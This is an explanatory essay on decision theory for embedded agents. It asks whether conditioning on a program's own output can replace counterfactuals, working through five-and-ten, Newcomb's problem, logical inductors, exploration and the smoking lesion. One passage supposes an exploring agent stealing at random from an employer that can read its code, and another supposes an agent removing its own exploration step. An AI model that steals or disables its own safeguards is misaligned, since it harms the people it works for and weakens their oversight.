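# Can conditional expectation serve as counterfactual reasoning for an agent uncertain of its own output?

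## What would it mean to use conditional expectation as a counterfactual?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what will come of them. In most versions of the theory, the agent should estimate how well things would go if it took each available action, then take the action with the best estimate. All but one of these estimates concern actions the agent will never take, which makes them counterfactual. A person comparing two job offers makes such estimates without much trouble, but they are harder to make sense of when the agent is a computer program and knows it. A deterministic program has exactly one output for a given input, so the claim that it returns any other is logically false, like a wrong answer to a sum.

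One response is to use conditional probability in place of the counterfactual. The agent does not know its own output while the program is still running, so it can calculate how much utility (a number for how much it values an outcome) to expect given that the output is a particular action. It can then use the result wherever its decision procedure requires a counterfactual. Much of the work on this idea comes from researchers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The idea also reopens a philosophical dispute, more than fifty years old, over whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the world.

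### An impossible supposition

Let A() be the program of an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where only the money matters. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the five-and-ten problem. The right answer is obviously ten, so suppose A() returns "ten". The sentence "A() = five" is then false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". Anyone who has the code can refute it just by running the code. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible a counterpossible. "If A() returned five, the agent would have five dollars" is a counterpossible, though it sounds like an ordinary conditional.

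Classical logic handles such sentences badly. By the principle of explosion, a contradiction implies every sentence, so "A() = five" implies both that the agent gets five dollars and that it gets a million. Mathematicians do better in practice. When asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they often answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give as an example of a reasonable answer to a question about an impossibility. No satisfactory general theory explains how mathematicians do this. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask which laws of logic are violated when a deterministic algorithm outputs something other than what it outputs, and how the violation affects other algorithms. They leave open whether the question is meaningful.

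A hardware fault could make the machine pick up the five, but it would not change the value of A(). Imagining a different program in A()'s place does not help either. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) try this in *Functional Decision Theory*, in a case where somebody has studied the agent's decision function, d, to predict the agent. The agent asks how it would fare if it ran some other function, f, but the prediction is still a prediction of d. To make the prediction match the action, the agent has to imagine the predictor predicting as if d behaved like f, which is again a counterpossible because d does not behave like f.

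Many everyday counterfactuals do not raise this problem, and they serve a different purpose. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* considers the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who wonders what would have happened if it had will probably conclude that Hitler would have used them. Someone who instead adds the supposition to everything they already know, including that no such weapon went off, will infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented their use. People use "would have" sentences to explain, to blame and to express regret, and a theory of what those sentences mean has to fit how competent speakers use them.

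Using conditional expectation as a counterfactual is a proposal about how to choose. The counterfactual has to give the agent a number for each option before it chooses, and the natural test is how well agents do when they choose by those numbers. It doesn't have to match what English speakers mean by "would", even if some of the resulting sentences sound odd. "Counterfactual expectation" here means the utility an agent expects if it were to take an action, by whatever rule it uses for such suppositions, and conditioning is one candidate for that rule.

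### Not yet knowing one's own output

An observer can know a program's text without knowing what it returns. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. She might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that she did not see, and she would have to look at the coin to find out. Or she might know everything about the set-up and still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and she has not worked it out. This second kind of uncertainty, which she can resolve by thinking alone, is called logical uncertainty. It concerns facts that already follow from what one knows.

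Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the output of a program whose code and input are known. If one sentence implies another, the implied sentence must be at least as probable. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a true sentence of arithmetic follows from anything, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, if A() returns ten, a reasoner who obeyed the probability axioms and knew the code and input of A() would give "A() = ten" probability 1 before the agent had begun to think.

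A real agent, however, deliberates by running A(), so it cannot finish the computation before it decides. Until then, it can give "A() = five" probability 0.1 and "A() = ten" probability 0.9 without contradicting anything it has worked out so far. One of the two sentences is a logical falsehood, but the agent does not know which. It may still foresee its choice by some shortcut before the computation ends, and then give the other action probability zero. *Embedded Agency* notes that conditioning on an action with probability zero means dividing by zero.

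### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose that both probabilities are positive. Write A for the agent's action, U for utility, and P for the agent's current beliefs. The probability of an outcome o given action a is

P(o | A=a) = P(o and A=a) / P(A=a)

and the conditional expectation of utility weights the utility of each outcome, u(o), by that probability:

E[U | A=a] = Σ P(o | A=a) · u(o), summed over outcomes o.

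Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to take the action with the highest E[U | A=a]. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the easy case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, passing without studying at 5, and failing without studying at −2. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied, so if she gave passing the same probability under both options, she would not study. But she expects to pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The expected utility of studying is then 1 · 0.9 − 8 · 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 · 0.2 − 2 · 0.8 = −0.6, so under EDT she should study.

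Studying causes passing, so nobody objects to letting the probability of a pass vary with the action. The objections begin where an action is a sign of something that it does not bring about. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to take the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not influence. Its standard formula replaces conditioning with an operation called do:

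take the action with the highest E[U | do(A=a)].

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the do-operator for causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. To compute the effect of do(A=a), one cuts every arrow that leads into A, sets A to a by hand, and then recomputes only what lies downstream. Ordinary conditioning leaves the arrows in place, so that learning A=a also changes one's opinion of whatever produced the action, and of anything else those causes produced. Let z stand for a full description of everything the action does not influence. The two expectations are then

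E[U | A=a] = Σ P(z | A=a) · E[U | A=a, z]

E[U | do(A=a)] = Σ P(z) · E[U | A=a, z]

with both sums running over the possible z. They differ only in the weights. An agent that follows EDT lets its action inform it about z, and an agent that follows CDT does not. Where the action carries no news about z the weights match and so do the recommendations. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition in terms of correlation: the theories agree whenever the action causes every correlation between itself and other things.

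That condition fails easily. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. The conditional expectation differs from the causal one because it reflects her possible reasons for the act as well as its results.

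### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two rules give different answers is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and she put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

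Let utility equal dollars. Given that the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and given that it takes both, with probability 0.01. Conditioning therefore yields

E[U | one box] = 0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $0 = $990,000

E[U | both boxes] = 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000

and an agent that follows EDT takes one box. The result does not depend on a nearly infallible predictor. With these payoffs one box comes out ahead as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%, a hair better than a coin toss.

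For the causal calculation, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The action does not influence the contents, so p is the same under both interventions:

E[U | do(one box)] = p · $1,000,000

E[U | do(both boxes)] = p · $1,001,000 + (1 − p) · $1,000 = p · $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so an agent that follows CDT takes both even if it is almost certain that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

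Neither side has persuaded the other. Defenders of taking one box argue that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of taking both argue that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would tell the agent to take the extra $1,000, whatever she saw there. They add that the people who left with a million were lucky to be offered better options, much as business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers but didn't become rich by flying business class.

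The puzzle looks somewhat different when the agent is a program, because the predictor might have made her forecast by examining A() or running a copy of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads the answer on one can be confident about what the other displays. Pearl's operator removes this connection by cutting the arrows into the agent's physical act, while conditioning keeps it.

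### Prices for logical sentences

An agent that conditions on "A() = one box" needs sensible probabilities for sentences about what programs return before it has run those programs. The best-known way to get these probabilities is a logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. Later results about self-reasoning agents rely on it.

The construction treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each logical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the probability the inductor gives the sentence that day. A slow deductive process, which can be thought of as a growing database of proved theorems, runs alongside the market. Traders look at the prices so far and buy or sell. A trader counts as efficient if it can compute its trading strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

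*Logical Induction* gives the example of a bad market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. If a trader buys one share a day, then once the sentence is proved each share is worth $1, and the market keeps losing 50 cents a day to the trader. More precisely, the trader's holdings are valued each day under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far permit. The trader exploits the market if those values never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Roughly, for any single trader one can find prices at which it gains nothing by trading, and one can merge the traders into a single composite trader that includes more of them each day.

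The no-exploitation condition constrains behaviour in the market, and good reasoning about programs follows from it. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. The prices of the three possible answers for input n come to sum to about $1, even when running the program on n would take far too long. If the answers follow an efficiently detectable pattern, the prices come to reflect it, because otherwise a trader could profit from it. If there is no such pattern, the prices settle at the observed frequencies. For example, a logical inductor assigns a probability of 10% to a remote, hard-to-compute digit of π being 7. It treats A() like any other program, so it prices the possible outputs of A() in the same way.

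Prices also give expectations. For a quantity between 0 and 1 that a program defines, one can divide the interval into n equal steps and average the prices of the sentences "the quantity exceeds i/n" for i from 0 to n − 1. A logically uncertain utility then has an expected value on each day, and *Logical Induction* shows that such expectations behave as one would hope. A conditional probability is the price of the conjunction divided by the price of the condition. Conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. But this guarantees nothing when the new axiom contradicts the old ones, as "A() = a" does for every action a that the agent does not take. For those actions, the quality of the conditional prices depends entirely on what the inductor learned from similar decisions.

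A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own current prices and expectations, which seems to allow paradoxes. One example is the sentence "this sentence is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and worth buying; otherwise it is false and worth selling. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the price, so that there is some price between buying and selling at which nobody trades. As a result, the inductor's estimates of its own prices are accurate, but not to unlimited precision. An agent that chooses by comparing two of the inductor's expectations will therefore often be able to predict its own action, except when the two are very close.

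These guarantees hold in the limit, or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern long sequences of questions, so theorems about agents that use logical inductors tend to describe how the agent decides on each day n as n grows. A logical inductor supplies only beliefs, so a rule for acting on them has to come from elsewhere.

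### The proposal

The rule in question is short. Let the agent's beliefs cover its own program A() and a description of the world that contains it. For each available action a, the agent computes

E[U | A()=a]

and returns the action for which this is highest. It uses this number in place of a semantics for impossible suppositions. The rule includes no account of what the world would be like if A() returned something that it does not return, and no list of which logical facts would change along with it. All it needs are the agent's probabilities while the output is still unknown to it.

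In Newcomb's problem, the agent might price "A() = one box" at 40 cents and "A() = one box, and the opaque box is full" at 39.6 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a conditional probability of 0.99 that the box is full, so the expected payoff of one-boxing is $990,000. If "A() = both boxes" is priced at 60 cents and "A() = both boxes, and the opaque box is full" at 0.6 cents, the conditional probability is 0.01 and the expected payoff is $11,000. Because of the division, the comparison doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to take each action. The overall probability of a full box is 0.402, and an agent that used this number for both actions would compare $402,000 for one box with $403,000 for both.

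The agent conditions on its program's output, not just on one body's movements, and this matters when there are copies. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. For an agent that knows the other runs the same program, the conditional expectation is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Holding fixed the probability p that the other cooperates gives 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, which favours defection. They also describe an opponent who matches the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Conditioning handles this case without any extra rules, giving 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4 for defecting.

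The main rival approach needs extra structure to reach the same answers. Yudkowsky and Soares keep Pearl's operator but apply it to a variable for the output of the agent's decision function. This requires a graph showing how every other fact depends on that output, and they call working out such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In a footnote, they mention conditioning on the function's output instead, but set this aside because they lack a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. Conditional prices partly fill that gap, as long as the sentence still has a positive price. Soares and Fallenstein had considered conditioning on the output three years earlier and feared that it would bring back many of EDT's difficulties.

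Their worry is one of two common reactions to the proposal. On this view, conditioning on "A() = a" is simply EDT with a logical sentence in place of a physical one, so it makes EDT's known errors, such as giving up a harmless pleasure because it correlates with a disease (the smoking lesion problem). The other reaction is that this objection does not apply to an agent that knows itself well enough, because such an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations coincide, and EDT and CDT recommend the same actions. Supporters often abbreviate this claim to "CDT=EDT".

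## What if the agent is certain it will not take an action?

Both reactions assume that E[U | A=a] is defined, which requires the agent to assign positive probability to action a. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so if P(A=a) = 0, then P(o and A=a) = 0 for every outcome o, and P(o | A=a) is 0/0. The conditional expectation is a weighted sum of these fractions, so it is also undefined. The agent's other beliefs do not determine a value for P(o | A=a), because any value multiplied by P(A=a) = 0 gives P(o and A=a) = 0.

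Soares and Fallenstein's first objection to evidential reasoning is that, in a deterministic environment, an accurate enough description of the world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. The agent then has a defined expectation only for the action it will take, and nothing to compare it with. Causal decision theory avoids the problem because computing do(A=a) never requires dividing by the probability of the action. Jessica Taylor counts this in its favour in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. She adds that the causal counterfactual is also strange, because it describes a world in which a physical law fails at the moment of choice, and that failure could have important consequences besides the action.

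### How an agent can settle for five dollars

Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain it will take the $5. It correctly calculates that E[U | A=5] = 5. But E[U | A=10] is 0/0, so any value its program supplies for it is consistent with the agent's other beliefs. If that value is 0, the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, as it expected, so it never finds out that it was wrong about the $10.

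An agent that is certain it will take the $10 can hold equally baseless beliefs about the $5 without harm, because such beliefs do damage only when they concern the better action. *Embedded Agency* compares this agent to a person who thinks they would have to be blind to pick up the $5. The belief is odd, but the person still leaves with $10.

Scott Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that even a learning agent can keep taking the $5. His agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, each time picking the bill with the higher conditional expectation according to a logical inductor's prices. One of the inductor's traders starts with most of the money and buys conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if their condition turns out false. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, which is accurate, and that the agent will get less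 than $5 if it takes the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the bet about the $10 lapses and the trader keeps enough money to make the same bets next time. No other trader is rich enough to move the price much. The market still counts as a logical inductor, since nobody can make money by betting against the trader on the $10 when those bets always lapse.

A reader replied that an inductor respecting every theorem proved so far would take the $10, because it is easy to prove that this agent gets whatever amount it takes. But Garrabrant's example represents harder decisions, where the agent cannot prove the results of its actions and has to learn from experience.

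Agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If S had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true because the agent would get $5, and the second half would be true because its "if" part would be false. The agent can therefore prove that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this can also prove S. So the agent finds a proof that it gets $0 if it takes the $10, and it takes the $5.

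### Forcing every action to happen

The obvious repair is to keep the probability of every action above zero. Real hardware fails now and then, so an agent could always reserve a little probability for a fault that makes it pick up the other bill. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which this kind of uncertainty does not help. An agent will take the better of two actions only if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. Given that it takes the better action, something has gone wrong with it, and it would pay a large sum for a reset. Suppose that the better action is worth 10, the worse one 5, and that a damaged agent goes on to do harm worth 100. Then

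E[U | better action] = 10 − 100 = −90

and the agent stays with the worse action. The probability of a cosmic ray does not appear in the result, so it makes no difference how small it is. The conditional expectation is well defined, but it mostly measures the cost of a malfunction.

Exploration is a more deliberate remedy, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever it thinks of that action. The rich trader in Garrabrant's example then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10 while exploring, until the trader can no longer hold the price down. The agent eventually takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of occasions.

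This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, as *Embedded Agency* points out, it could treat exploration as a separate case and fail to apply what it learned to ordinary decisions. A deterministic program has no source of randomness, but it can use a logical inductor instead. For each day n, let X_n be the sentence "the price of X_n on day n is below ε", and let the agent explore whenever X_n is true. Like the sentence about its own 50-cent price, X_n ends up priced very close to its threshold, so the inductor can do little better than give exploration a probability of ε. When X_n is true, the agent takes the action it considers least likely given that it is exploring, so it takes each of its k actions at least about ε/k of the time. LIEDT and LICDT, two agents built on logical inductors, both explore this way.

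Under the chicken rule, which comes from agents that rely on proofs, an agent that is sure it will not take an action takes it. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so if the agent's axioms prove only true sentences, no such proof exists and the rule never applies. The rule also interferes with the argument from Löb's theorem. That argument needs the agent to prove that if it finds a proof of S, it does not take the $10, and the agent can no longer prove this without first ruling out that the chicken rule will apply.

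A probabilistic version of the rule has the agent take any action whose probability has fallen below ε. In this version the agent does sometimes take such actions, so the rule becomes a form of exploration.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a case that the rule may miss. An agent pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. One could probably prove from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. One could also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture a 10. Supposing that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which one can derive any value for the $10, including zero. The rule is triggered by proofs about the action, and this derivation doesn't go through one.

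*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a more selective kind of exploration. In each round, the agent estimates its reward and compares the estimate with a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it has tried the hypothesis's recommendations and the rewards have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. The agent's estimates also must not exceed, on average, the rewards it receives.

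In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. An agent that always takes the $5 can estimate its reward at no more than 0.5 on average. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" predicts a higher reward, so the agent has to test it, and every test yields 1. Because the tests never fall short of the prediction, the agent has to raise its estimate to 1, and it can earn that much only by taking the $10 nearly every time.

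### What exploration costs

An agent that explores forever will eventually try everything, including a button that destroys the world. If it presses the button with probability 1/1000 at each decision, the probability that it has not yet done so is about 37% after a thousand decisions and 0.005% after ten thousand. Exploring less and less often only delays the press. If the agent presses the button with probability 1/n on day n, starting on day 2, the share of days on which it explores shrinks to zero, but the probability that it has not pressed the button by the end of day N is only 1/N.

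Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion does not avoid this. If a hypothesis predicts the maximum reward for pressing the button, any agent with a lower estimate has to test that hypothesis again and again. Their theory covers only the reward in the current round, so it leaves out the irreversible harm that makes the button a problem.

*Musings on Exploration* lists experiments that would be inadvisable, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward near the ground, and argues that a capable agent would remove its own exploration step. On this view, an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments and favours simple ones, works this way. But it can get stuck much like the agent that takes the $5. If it has an unlucky prior, it gives high probability to a world where any departure from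 one fixed series of actions leads to hell, so it never departs. The essay accepts this and suggests that the agent defer to a human early on, whenever it suspects a trap. One reader doubted that agents would remove exploration, since an agent that understood how exploration helped its reasoning might keep it.

Estimates for rare actions are also less reliable. The conditional expectation is a ratio, and dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the numerator. If P(A=a) is 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.5 in the result.

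Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so it can condition on any action without exploring. In one very simple environment, the reward, 0 or 1, always equals the action. Yet for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule, however long the sequence runs. A conditional probability can therefore be defined and still be wrong about something very simple. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one. They also show that rescaling the prior so that its probabilities sum to one removes the failure in deterministic environments.

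An action can also have different results depending on whether an agent takes it at random or on purpose. *Embedded Agency* describes an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its code. Stealing at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer might not foresee it or might not punish a single anomaly. If the agent stole as a policy, the interviewer would see that and not hire it. The agent would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about stealing from its exploratory thefts.

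### Conditional probability as a limit

Taylor's solution does without exploration. She noticed that the belief that traps the agent in the five-and-ten problem is extremely unstable. Let δ be the probability that the agent takes the $10. Then

E[U | A=10] = (δ · 10) / δ = 10 for every δ > 0,

and the answer disappears only when δ is exactly zero. One can therefore define the conditional expectation at zero as the limit of its values at small positive probabilities.

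Self-reference makes this harder to carry out. An agent that works out every possible world before it chooses has to work out worlds in which it is doing the same thing. One way to stop this regress is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a randomised program returns 1 with more than a given probability. The program can consult the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. As *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) explains, the oracle avoids contradiction because it can answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

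Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to construct agents that predict their own actions and reason evidentially. They prove that, in games with other agents, such agents converge to policies close to the best response to their own beliefs. An agent that always takes the $5 because it believes the $10 is worthless also fits that description. Taylor suspected that an ordinary reflective oracle would allow this outcome, since its answers about actions with probability zero could be arbitrary.

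Her conditional oracle compares two conditional probabilities. Given four programs m1, n1, m2 and n2, it answers whether m1 is more likely to return 1 given that n1 does, or m2 given that n2 does. To avoid division, the definition compares two products:

P(m1=1 and n1=1) · P(n2=1) and P(m2=1 and n2=1) · P(n1=1).

The oracle must answer 1 if the left product is larger and 0 if the right one is. If n1 or n2 has no chance of returning 1, both products are zero and the oracle may answer anything, which is the 0/0 problem again.

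To remove this freedom, Taylor considers probability distributions over oracles and calls a distribution fully mixed if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. An agent whose action depends on the oracle's answer then takes each action with positive probability, so questions about its actions have definite answers. A fully mixed distribution Q "leads to" a distribution Q′ if oracles drawn from Q′ correctly answer questions about programs that consult oracles drawn from Q. Any other Q leads to Q′ if some sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches Q while distributions they lead to approach Q′. Such a Q also leads to any mixture of these Q′.

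Her reflection condition requires a distribution to lead to itself. She proves that every finite set of programs that always halt has at least one reflective distribution. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that games have equilibria. She also proves that under every reflective distribution, the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 with probability 1.

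In the second proof, the $10 counts as a win and the $5 as a loss, and the agent asks the oracle which action makes a win more likely. Each fully mixed distribution in the sequence gives both actions positive probability, so the chance of winning is 1 given that the agent takes the $10 and 0 given that it takes the $5. Every distribution that these lead to must therefore assign probability 1 to the answer "ten", and so must the limit. A reflective distribution leads to itself, so it also assigns probability 1 to "ten".

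Taylor calls the theory COEDT and compares it to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which in game theory keeps only the equilibria that still make sense if players have a tiny chance of slipping. In COEDT, the slips occur only in the sequence of distributions that defines the agent's conditionals, so the agent can have an expectation about pressing the button without pressing it. But the agent needs a description of the world as a program, so COEDT doesn't help an agent that has to discover by trial what the button does. Taylor left open whether the construction could work with logical uncertainty.

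Taking the limit also preserves any errors in the conditional expectations along the sequence. In the cosmic-ray example, the expectation is −90 at every positive probability of a fault, so its limit is −90 too. COEDT has a similar problem when two agents act in turn. Suppose Alice can end the game with utility 0 for both or pass control to Bob, who chooses between 0.5 and 1 for both. Bob should choose 1. But suppose that, along the sequence, nine tenths of the probability of Bob's choosing 1 comes from oracles that also make Alice end the game. Then Bob's expectation given that he chooses 1 is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, so he chooses 0.5. Alice always passes control in the limit, but Bob still gives up half the available utility because his expectation counts the cases where she ends the game. Taylor had proposed using chains of agents like this to choose among three or more actions, but later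 added a note that the method sometimes fails.

### A belief that exploration cannot test

Exploration helps because the agent eventually sees what each action leads to. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Abram Demski describes a case where the agent never sees this. In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are glass. The small box holds $100, and the large one holds either $1,000 or nothing. A perfect predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills the large box for the real agent. Otherwise, the predictor leaves it empty.

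Suppose the agent uses a logical inductor and explores pseudorandomly. The simulation includes the exploration, so if the agent would take both boxes on seeing them full, even through exploration, the predictor leaves the large one empty. The real agent therefore sees a full large box only when it is going to take that box alone. Its probability of one-boxing, given that it sees a full large box, must converge to 1, and its probability of two-boxing to 0. Demski writes at one point that the agent has to give probability zero to one-boxing, but his later reasoning makes clear that he means two-boxing.

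Bets about what happens when the agent sees a full box and takes both boxes never pay out, so a trader with enough initial wealth can set that expectation as it likes without losing money through exploration. If the trader bets that two-boxing would be catastrophic, the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000 nearly every time. If the trader bets that two-boxing would pay more than $1,000, which would look reasonable because two full boxes hold $1,100, the agent two-boxes. The agent then finds the large box empty except when it is about to explore by one-boxing. If that happens once in a hundred rounds and the agent collects $100 in the others, it averages $109 a round. The agent is also nearly certain that it one-boxes whenever it sees a full box, although its program would almost always take both.

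The chicken rule makes the problem worse. Once the agent is confident that it will one-box on seeing a full box, the rule makes it take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent loses the $1,000 no matter how good its expectations are.

The inductor learns, as a mathematical fact, that the agent's program takes both boxes when its input is a full box, and it can observe that the large box is empty in those rounds. The decision procedure doesn't use this information, because it assumes that a box it sees as full really is full. Demski suggests that the agent should instead allow that it might be the simulated copy. A simulated agent can see a full box and take both, so neither action would have probability zero. He no longer endorses the wider approach he built on this idea, but he still agrees with most of the observations behind it.

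## Does conditioning on one's own output repeat the errors of evidential decision theory?

Critics argue that an agent with an accurate conditional expectation for every action can still be choosing by the wrong quantity, because E[U | A=a] counts what an action reveals as well as what it brings about. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) complained that noncausal decision theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that evidential agents favour acts that provide good news about the world even when those acts make the world worse.

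### How the charge works

Conditioning on A() = a changes the agent's probability for everything it believes to be correlated with that output, including things the output does not influence, such as whether the agent already has a disease. If the agent cares about being healthy, an action that is a sign of good health will have a higher conditional expectation than its effects alone would give it. The agent will then give up something it values to take that action, and the critic concludes that it gets only good news about its health in return.

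One can calculate how much weight the news gets. Let z again describe everything the action does not influence. The difference between the conditional expectations of two actions, a and b, splits into two sums:

E[U | A=a] − E[U | A=b] = Σ P(z | A=a) · (E[U | A=a, z] − E[U | A=b, z]) + Σ (P(z | A=a) − P(z | A=b)) · E[U | A=b, z]

The first sum is the average difference the action makes with the circumstances held fixed. The second is the difference in how good the circumstances look. A causal decision theorist keeps the first sum, weighted by P(z), and drops the second. An agent that conditions will accept a loss in the first sum whenever there is a larger gain in the second. This holds whether "A=a" describes a bodily movement or the output of a program.

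### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook with the exam example, points out that the companies expected people who believed this to keep smoking. Under evidential decision theory, those people should apparently quit anyway. The smoking lesion problem is a version of this story in which smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both illness and the desire to smoke.

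The following figures are invented for illustration. Half of all people have the lesion. An urge to smoke occurs in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. People smoke in 80% of cases with the urge and 20% of cases without. Smoking is worth 10, and having the lesion costs 100. Then

P(smoke | lesion) = 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74

P(smoke | no lesion) = 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.26

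Since half of all people have the lesion, half of all people smoke, and Bayes' theorem gives P(lesion | smoke) = 0.74 and P(lesion | abstain) = 0.26. The conditional expectations are

E[U | smoke] = 10 − 0.74 · 100 = −64

E[U | abstain] = −0.26 · 100 = −26

so an agent that conditions on these figures abstains. Its preference for abstaining, 38, is made up of 48 in good news about the lesion minus the 10 that smoking is worth. If the agent instead holds the probability of the lesion fixed at q, it compares 10 − 100q with −100q, and smoking is better by 10 whatever q is.

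Pruss (2025), in *An odd decision theory*, makes the same point with smaller stakes. In the example, a gene eventually causes a horrible death and also makes its carriers very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream. An evidential agent will always choose the other flavour, however much worse it tastes.

Many people would like to smoke in the smoking lesion problem but take one box in Newcomb's. An agent that only conditions has trouble doing both. Yudkowsky and Soares, following an observation Gibbard and Harper made in 1978, show that renaming the variables turns a probability distribution for Newcomb's problem into one for the smoking lesion. "Predisposed to take both boxes" becomes "has the lesion", and "the box is empty" becomes "dies". Since the numbers stay the same, conditioning has to give the same recommendation in both problems.

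Yet Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem seem to differ. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if offered it before the predictor makes her forecast, because the commitment makes a full box much more likely. It would reject a binding commitment not to smoke, even if offered it before the cancer spreads, because that commitment does nothing for its health. On their view, the forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure and the cancer does not. Conditional probabilities alone don't show this difference.

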